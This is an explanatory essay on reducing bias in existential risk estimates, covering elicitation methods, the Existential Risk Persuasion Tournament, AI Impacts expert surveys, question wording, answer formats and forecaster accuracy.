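# Reducing bias in existential risk estimates: eliciting and testing expert and public judgement

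## What an existential risk estimate is and where bias can enter

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Researchers in the field study hazards including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They also estimate how likely each one is, mostly to help decide how to divide limited money, for example between asteroid surveys and laboratory safety. Humans have never gone extinct, so there is no record to count from, and a large share of the published figures rely on people's judgement. A planned procedure for obtaining such a judgement, usually a probability, is usually called elicitation. Much of the work on existential risk estimates consists of making elicitation less prone to bias, meaning error that pushes judgements in one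 direction.

### A degree of belief

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, distinguish two notions of probability. On the frequentist account, a probability is a regularity in repeated events, such as the share of sixes settling near one in six over ten thousand rolls of a die. On the Bayesian, or subjective, account, it is a level of belief. Because the twenty-first century can't be repeated, a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 can only be a probability in the Bayesian sense. Someone who asserts it is as confident that humanity will be extinct by 2100 as that a blind draw from an urn of 99 white balls and one red ball will come up red.

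Subjective does not mean arbitrary. A Bayesian starts from a prior, the probability held before looking at the evidence, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Two people who disagree can then work out whether they differ over the starting odds or over the ratio. In most sciences, the starting odds soon stop mattering as evidence accumulates. Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about extinction is so scarce that the starting odds keep a disproportionate weight. Any bias in them therefore mostly remains in the final estimate.

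An estimate is also incomplete unless it specifies the event and the deadline. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six was for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which some people could live through, and his deadline was 2120, as Rose Hadshar notes in a comparison of forecasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, instead cites it as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Estimates also depend on background assumptions, and Beard and colleagues generally read them as assuming that people will go on reducing risk about as much as they do now. They suspect this makes the figures too high, though they allow that economic development could make global systems more fragile and raise the true risk.

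For AI alone, *The Economics of p(doom)* lists probabilities ranging from 0% (AI pioneer Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI). These estimates are so far apart that most of them must be badly wrong.

### How researchers have produced the numbers

Beard and colleagues gathered 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard, and assessed ten methods that researchers had used or could use to estimate such likelihoods. They used informal judgement to grade each method on its rigour (how well it uses the little evidence there is), how it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results are to people who must act on them.

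| Method | Where the number comes from | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasoning about humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Toy models | Records of smaller events, or a short chain of events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | A logic diagram of how a system could fail | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
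| Bayesian networks | Linked variables with conditional probabilities | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Existing climate, epidemic or astronomical models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | The median or average of many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | An average that favours some judges, often on their track record | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
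| Enhanced solicitation | Training, careful questioning, structured discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Prices at which people trade on an outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best-known analytical argument is the doomsday argument, which treats a person living now as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Such a draw has a 95% chance of falling outside the first 5%, so there is a 95% chance that the total number of humans will be less than twenty times the number born so far. The argument uses no evidence about particular threats, such as bombs or viruses. Different versions give very different results: one gives a chance below 2.5% that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century.

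Toy models can produce very different estimates of the same risk, even though they start from data and so seem more reliable. For example, an analyst can estimate the danger of experiments that make influenza more transmissible by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that the infection then gets past biosecurity. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used this model, and so did the virologist Ron Fouchier. Beard and colleagues report that the resulting estimates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

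In 45% of the reviewed sources, the estimate rested at least partly on the opinion of the author or others, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These sources include every one on AI.

In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) complained that no existing estimate of extinction risk came from a rigorous and suitable method. They compared seven methods, several of which structure a single person's judgement. In simple elicitation, the assessor reflects and gives a figure. In evidential reasoning, the assessor states how much each piece of evidence supports each outcome, and may leave some support unassigned. Beard and colleagues give the example of human adaptability, which might lend 30% support to surviving the next thousand years and 10% to not surviving, with 60% assigned to neither. A formula then combines the support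 from each piece of evidence. In a third method, the assessor imagines extinction scenarios until they can think of no more, then judges what share of all possible futures those scenarios make up.

Tonn and Stiefel recommend combining methods, and even showing an expert panel the results of every method before asking for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues object that this would blend quite different perspectives into one, lose insight and introduce bias. The objection about bias seems fair to me, since a panel that has just read half a dozen figures will find it hard to judge independently of them.

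They recommend choosing the method that suits the question and the resources, because they find that no method is best overall. But they want much more use of structured expert judgement, in which several experts answer under a written protocol, with recorded reasons and a stated rule for combining the answers. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, had already asked for more expert elicitation and for a measure of confidence to go with each probability. They modelled this measure on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which use one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how sure the authors are.

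In a friendly reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum (2020) argued that the methods trade rigour against ease of use, that quick estimates tempt people to overlook their flaws, and that decision-makers often care less about the number than about the analysis behind it. The grades in the table mostly support him on the trade-off, since no method with high accessibility gets above low/medium for rigour. Weighted aggregation is an exception. It is hard to do but not very rigorous, because nobody can check an expert's record on events without precedent. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off but answered that the field could easily improve both rigour and ease of use. They have a point, because many of the estimates in their review came without stated reasons or uncertainty, which take very little effort to write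 down.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When Beard and colleagues wrote their review, no superforecasters had tried to estimate the chance of human extinction. Superforecasters are generalists who have been among the most accurate on short-run forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them for this estimate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June through October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, in a summary written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her own results table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so Williams's count must be right.

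The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and then, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. The organisers also had the superforecasters and experts debate each other. Teams wrote up the strongest case for their median forecast, along with arguments for higher and lower ones. Participants could earn money for persuasive reasoning and, on questions that extend past 2030, for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Many participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and few changed their minds.

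The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) defined a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, and its definition of extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute published the median forecasts for all causes combined in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and Hadshar published the medians for AI.

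| Event by 2100 | Domain experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Global catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of the particular hazard, so the expert figures for AI come from only about 30 AI specialists.

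### Bias, noise and the ways in

Some of the disagreement in such results is noise, meaning scatter with no common direction between judgements that ought to agree. An expert asked the same question on two occasions will give different answers. Two researchers asked experts on sea-level rise the same question two years apart, without letting them consult their first answers. Beard and colleagues warn that even in this case, a changed answer may mean that the expert learned something.

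Averaging judgements reduces noise but not shared bias. If each of n judges has the same bias b, plus independent scatter with variance s², the expected squared error of their average is b² + s²/n. Using a hundred judges instead of one divides the second term by a hundred and leaves the first unchanged. The XPT's short-run questions may illustrate a shared bias. On four questions about AI benchmarks and a mathematics competition, AI systems did better than most participants expected. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. Four related questions are a small sample, but adding more forecasters of the same kind would not have helped.

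Bias can enter an estimate at several points, starting with the judge's own thinking. Anchoring pulls an answer towards a number the judge has already seen. Someone who has just read Ord's estimate of one in six will probably answer closer to that figure than they otherwise would have. Availability means judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind, so a survey on pandemic risk in April 2020 might well have drawn higher answers than the new evidence justified. Overconfidence makes people give ranges that are too narrow. For example, someone might give ten ranges and feel 90% sure of each, when only six contain the true value. Beard and colleagues say that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few of the people who published subjective estimates gave any sign of having been trained.

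Motivational bias occurs when what people stand to gain or lose influences their estimates. David Manheim interviewed infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they would not let him quote them because they thought even discussing it could damage their reputations. Such career worries push down the estimates people state publicly. Funding and advocacy can push estimates in either direction. In the influenza dispute, Lipsitch and Inglesby were calling for a moratorium on the research, while Fouchier had carried out experiments of the kind they wanted to stop. These interests could have biased the estimates without either side being dishonest, because each step in the chain allows a range of defensible inputs, and small preferences at each step multiply.

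Selection bias can also enter through the choice of respondents. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about the risks may make people worry, or people who are already worried may read more about them. Either way, an organiser who recruits at an AI safety workshop will get a higher median estimate than one who recruits at a general machine-learning conference, even if every respondent answers with care.

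Format bias comes from the way a question asks people to express their answer. If a survey accepts only whole percentages, someone who thinks a risk is one in 50,000 must choose between 0% and 1%. In a public survey run alongside the XPT, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds than when they answered in percentages.

The last way in is combination, after everyone has answered. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, and the chance that it kills everyone if so:

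| | Someone builds it | Extinction if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Expert B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert C | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The median of the three people's products is 9%. Taking the median of each column first and multiplying those medians gives 50% × 50% = 25% from the same answers. The XPT results may show a similar effect. The superforecasters' median extinction risks for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and non-human causes add up to about 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause, which the organisers asked about separately, was 1%. Hazards missing from the list could explain part of the gap, but the medians for separate causes also need not add up to the median for the total.

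### Measuring bias without an outcome

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about three hundred of them. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened, and survival would barely favour one estimate over another. For example, the XPT's two medians, 1% and 6%, imply probabilities of 0.99 and 0.94 that humanity survives to 2100. If it does, Bayes' rule says the odds should move towards the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.99 ÷ 0.94, or about 1.05, after a wait of nearly eighty years.

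Accuracy on shorter-run questions would be the natural substitute for checking long-run forecasts directly. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, and it compared participants' scores on them with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so a good short-run record has so far given little reason to prefer the views of either the worried or the unworried. Some evidence also suggests that people judge differently when their forecasts won't be checked for a long time. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They think this is what would happen if people looked for confirming evidence when they were less likely to be embarrassed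 by the result. That explanation fits, but people who sincerely expect the danger to arrive late would produce the same pattern.

Researchers can still measure whether an estimate moves when something irrelevant changes. In a split-sample test they divide a panel at random and give the halves different versions of a question, for example with the same content in another order. The true answer, whatever it is, is the same for both halves. Call it t, and call the two medians a and b. On any scale the two errors must together cover the gap between the medians:

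|a − t| + |b − t| ≥ |a − b|

The median from at least one half of the panel is therefore wrong by at least half the gap, measured on a log scale. If the medians differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is off by a factor of ten or more, and we can know this before 2100. With small panels, some of the gap will be due to chance, so the test needs enough people to rule that out.

The test does not show which half is closer to the truth. It also misses any bias that both versions share. A panel could answer 3% to every wording tried and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

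## Writing the question and choosing the answer scale

Before a panel gives estimates, the organiser has to specify the event, the date, the cause, the assumptions about future policy, and the answer scale. Any of these choices can change the result even if the respondents' beliefs stay the same. Rewording extinction questions has changed median estimates by a factor of about two.

### The event

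Some of the most quoted estimates of AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed researchers at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the questions from earlier editions. In the best-known question, respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

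This wording covers two events, so nobody can recover the extinction estimate from the answer. A researcher who puts extinction at 1% and permanent disempowerment at 9% will answer 10%, and so will one who puts extinction at 10% and disempowerment at zero. The 2016 and 2022 editions had a vaguer question about the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", so each respondent had to decide what else was bad enough to count. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a median of 5% in both years and mentions that another team got 2% from a similar question.

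A numerical threshold helps, but joining two thresholds with "or" again lets experts interpret the question differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so an expert thinking of financial losses will give much higher probabilities than one thinking of deaths.

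Reporting a forecast in different words can change the event it refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its experts predicted what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then restored the original wording after readers objected (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*). The predicted share is quite different from the probability of the scenario, because if 23% of panelists do choose "rapid", most of the panel will have chosen something else.

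### The date

If a question sets no deadline, respondents may have different time periods in mind. In 2023, AI Impacts gave a separate group of 655 researchers a version of its question limited to the next 100 years. The median was 5% with or without the limit, while the mean was 14.4% with it and 16.2% without it. Most of these researchers may expect the danger within a century if it comes at all, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

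The deadline can also affect how divided a panel looks. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's research director described a later project with 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the groups gave 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, although the wider set of outcomes probably also narrowed the gap.

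A respondent's answer for 2100 also depends on when they expect very capable AI to exist, and question wording has had a large effect on the dates people give. AI Impacts asks some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. It asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable. The dates below are when the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance.

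| Edition | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is the main paper on the 2023 edition. Researchers answered the latest edition in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people they had invited by mistake. With response rates this low, it also matters who chose to reply.

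An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in the 2024 edition, the occupation question produced a date 56 years later than the task question did, and the gap was larger in every earlier edition. According to Portfolio, the survey team don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording may contribute. The occupation question has traditionally followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought obstacles to mind.

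*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. They are a serious problem for extinction estimates because someone thinking of 2042 is considering 58 years in which AI could cause a disaster before 2100, while someone thinking of 2098 is considering only two.

Estimates of timing also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts gives some people a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year. It gives others a year and asks for the probability. Answers from people given the year tend to imply later dates, and the survey's headline figures combine both sets of answers.

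### The cause

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked 661 researchers a version of the extinction question about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI systems. The median answer was 10%, against 5% for the version about AI advances of any kind. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, which also includes outcomes caused by people misusing systems that work as intended.

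Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The means, 19.4% and 16.2%, are also closer than the medians. Still, naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome look more likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered an explanation. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a level of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

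P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. Splitting A into named parts, which they called unpacking, usually raises its total support, because the names are reminders. In one of their experiments, students gave an average probability of 58% that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

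The same could happen with extinction. Suppose people asked about "extinction" and "survival" find 2 units of support for extinction and 98 for survival, so they judge the probability of extinction to be 2%. If naming AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes raises support for extinction to 3 units, the judged probability rises to 3 ÷ 101, or about 3%, even though no one has learned anything new.

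Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found a related effect that depends on the number of options. People tend to start by spreading probability evenly over whatever options they see, and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen called the result partition dependence. It can be written as

answer = w × (k ÷ n) + (1 − w) × p

where p is what the person would say on full reflection, n is the number of options, k is how many of them are forms of extinction, and w is the weight left on the even spread. A weight of just 5%, chosen here for illustration, has large effects on small probabilities:

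| Options on the form | Total for extinction if p = 1% | Total for extinction if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction; survival | 3.45% | 2.51% |
| Four causes of extinction; survival | 4.95% | 4.01% |
| Nine causes of extinction; survival | 5.45% | 4.51% |

Listing more causes raises the total in both columns. In each row, two people whose considered beliefs differ a hundredfold give nearly the same answer, which is more worrying.

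Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. An organiser can reduce it by dividing survival into several options too, for example by population size. Asking for the total as well as the parts lets respondents see when the figures don't add up. Totals built from parts are not necessarily too high. In the XPT, the superforecasters' medians for separate causes added up to less than half of their median for extinction from any cause.

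### Future policy

A forecast of a disaster contains a forecast of what people will do to prevent it. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of strict AI regulation, a 1% risk of extinction with it and a 21% risk without it. Their overall estimate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

One person may put the risk from AI at 5% because they expect the government to regulate it. Someone else may think that regulation makes no difference and that the risk is 5% either way. If the question doesn't mention policy, both will answer 5%. A government that then treats 5% as low enough to leave AI alone will have misread the first person, whose estimate assumed it would act. A reader commenting on an essay by Richard Hanania made this point about AI forecasts, suggesting that some of the optimists may be predicting that governments will restrict the technology.

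The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assessed 24 AI risks under two policy scenarios. Under business as usual, they judged that 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power. The policy assumptions affected the experts' estimates, but the counts don't show by how much. A risk that drops from 11% to 9% changes the count as much as one that drops from 60% to 9%.

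Adding a policy assumption to an old question makes the new answers hard to compare with the old ones. The organisers of a public event at Harvard added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the AI Impacts extinction question and replaced free numerical answers with ranges. Before the event, the audience's median fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to an audience that chose to attend, and also lists the wording, the ranges and more than two years of AI progress, but how much each contributed is unknown.

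Even a carefully stated condition can leave its cause unclear. "If governments regulate AI strictly" could make respondents imagine that something alarming has already happened, because that is when governments tend to regulate. They might then give a higher estimate of the risk than if the same regulation were adopted in calm conditions. Wording such as "suppose that governments adopt these rules next January, for reasons unrelated to any AI accident" comes closer to eliciting their view of the policy's effect.

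### Percentages and odds

In the public survey run alongside the XPT, 912 college graduates gave their estimates in percentages. Their medians were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the institute recruited the graduates through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

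The researchers then returned to the same sample, this time first giving ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
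|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The researchers had returned to the same group, so differences in beliefs between two samples can't explain ratios this large. Plausibly, many people had no number in mind, thought extinction was very unlikely, and chose a figure that looked very low on the form. If the form used percentages, that might be 2%, since people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99. After reading about lightning and presidents, they might choose one in several million.

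Rodriguez and Harris's interview includes an example from outside the survey. A New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist, and then suggested about 15%.

The odds answers appear to be biased too. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet over the next century at about one in a million, and astronomers understand this hazard unusually well. The public's odds figure for extinction from all causes together was fifteen times lower. The odds medians were also close to the president example, as one would expect if the examples acted as anchors. When the institute removed the lowest examples in a further survey, several participants chose the lowest one that remained.

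The answer format and the examples changed together, so the survey can't show which of them mattered. Going back to people with a list of rare events may also have hinted that their first answers were too high. An experiment could separate these influences by randomly assigning new participants to four groups:

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | A: 5% in the existing survey | B: not tried; lightning appears as 0.0003% |
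| "1 in X" | C: not tried | D: 1 in 15 million in the existing survey |

Let a, b, c and d be the base-10 logarithms of the medians of groups A, B, C and D, so that a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. The average effect of the format is ½[(c − a) + (d − b)], and the average effect of the examples is ½[(b − a) + (d − c)]. These add up to d − a, which is −5.9 in the existing data. A median of about 1 in 20 in group C would suggest that the format has no effect without the examples, while a median of about 1 in 15 million in group B would suggest that the examples alone can produce the whole difference. A fifth group could answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five with a die, to test whether the format still produces tiny answers.

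The obvious next step is to repeat the survey with experts and superforecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute had not done by September 2024, according to Rodriguez and Harris. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in these groups because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If the change reduced the experts' estimate by a factor only a thousandth as large as the public's, their 6% would still fall by a factor of 750, to about 1 in 12,500.

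The institute also promised research on low-probability forecasts in general. Pavel Atanasov leads an experiment that compares ways of asking, using questions whose answers researchers can check. In the interview, Karger illustrated this by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she moved to 1 in 70,000, and the answer he had in mind was about 1 in 50,000. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate forecasts, but Karger did not yet know whether this would hold up. Even if it does, the same methods might not work for extinction. Lightning and stings are similar kinds of death with good records, and it is much less obvious which examples resemble the end of humanity.

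### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People also prefer certain numbers, especially 50%, often because they use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) tested whether a different answer format reduces this by randomly assigning 5,366 Dutch adults to one of three formats for questions about dying, flu and other health outcomes. Some typed a number, some clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%, and some clicked on a line where a magnifier then opened around the chosen point.

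When people typed their answers, 31% of responses were exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, compared with 5% on either the plain line or the magnifier line. Part of this drop occurred because the lines recorded two decimal places, and a click seldom lands on exactly 50.00. After rounding to whole percentages, the shares were 32% for typing, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnifier. The extra precision did not seem to add noise, since answers on the lines matched people's age, health and behaviour at least as well as typed ones. People with weaker number skills benefited most from the lines.

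This kind of line is much less suitable for extinction risk. If it is 500 pixels wide, each pixel is 0.2%, so nobody can mark anything between zero and 1 in 500. The magnifier allows only two decimal places, so the smallest chance above zero it can record is 1 in 10,000. An older design enlarged the range from 0% to 1% for everyone, and critics objected that this lowered people's answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe a way to avoid this, in which people first answer on the ordinary line and only those who answer below 1% see the enlarged range. But someone who clicks on 2% to mean "very unlikely" would never see it.

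A logarithmic scale makes room for small probabilities by putting equal distances between 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but its midpoint depends on where the organiser ends it. The midpoint is 1 in 1,000 if the scale runs from certainty to 1 in a million, and 1 in a million if it runs from certainty to 1 in a trillion.

Round numbers can also make a trend look larger. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, the median answer to AI Impacts' general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In the 2024 edition, 51% of respondents across all three versions gave at least 10%, according to Portfolio. When most people choose 1%, 5%, 10% or 25%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or more, and a few people can be enough to cause that jump.

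### Rewriting a question

Consider "How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity?", with a box for a percentage. "Destroy" could mean extinction or permanent subjection, there is no deadline, and it is unclear whether an engineered pandemic counts if its makers used AI. A more careful version might read:

> What is the chance that fewer than 5,000 humans are alive at any time from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2100, and that this would not have happened without AI? Include deaths from a weapon or pathogen that people could not have made without AI. (a) First, answer for the world as you expect it to go, including whatever governments and companies do about AI. (b) Then answer again, supposing that governments adopt no new rules on AI after 1 January 2027 and that companies keep their present safety practices. You may type a percentage or "1 in X". The other form will appear beside it, and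 you can change your answer. If you have no estimate, tick "no estimate" instead of writing 50%.

The 5,000 threshold comes from the XPT. Permanent disempowerment and extinction from any cause each get a separate question. The second lets respondents check that their estimate of extinction from one cause is no higher than their estimate for all causes. Showing probabilities both as percentages and as "1 in X" should help respondents notice that 2% means 1 in 50, though this is a reasonable guess that hasn't been tested. The form leaves out examples of rare events until an experiment shows which ones improve accuracy. An organiser who wants to include them could give half the panel a list ending at 1 in 1,000 and the other half a list ending at 1 in 10 million, and publish both medians.

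## Choosing whose judgement to ask for

After settling the wording, an organiser has to decide who will answer, and this choice can greatly change the estimate. In the XPT, the experts' median for human extinction was six times the superforecasters', even though both groups answered the same questions and spent months discussing them.

### Knowledge and track records

Domain experts know things that other people would have to look up or couldn't find at all. A virologist may have a sense of how often laboratory workers infect themselves without reporting it, and a researcher at an AI company may have seen results that the company won't publish for months. But nobody's expertise covers the whole route to extinction. An estimate of extinction risk from AI may depend partly on how many people would survive a long failure of the food supply, and someone who trains language models has no special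 insight into that.

Experts also choose their fields, sometimes because they already think the hazard is serious. Of the XPT's domain experts, 42% had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may have been right to worry, but their median estimate may partly reflect who enters the field.

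Superforecasters have a track record that others have checked, but most of it comes from questions that resolve fairly soon, such as who will win an election. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that forecasting tournaments fit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the usual winning method as taking a base rate from history and adjusting it slightly for whatever is unusual about the present, but there is no such base rate for human extinction.

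Forecasters with good records don't always agree with each other either. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that 13 members of Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The XPT superforecasters gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A takeover need not kill that many people, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

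### How accurate the XPT's participants were

The best evidence on whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. The institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

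Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly.

Losing to the "no change" formula on rare events is poor evidence that a forecaster's risk estimates are too high. Applied to extinction, the formula gives a probability of zero, so it will score better than anyone who gives a higher probability for as long as humanity survives. In that case, the squared-error penalty is 0.0036 for a forecast of 6%, 0.0001 for a forecast of 1%, and zero for the formula.

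Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the difference in accuracy between the two groups. At least on these questions, combining several people's forecasts mattered far more than which group they came from.

Despite this parity, the groups differed greatly on AI. The table shows the average probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

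| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

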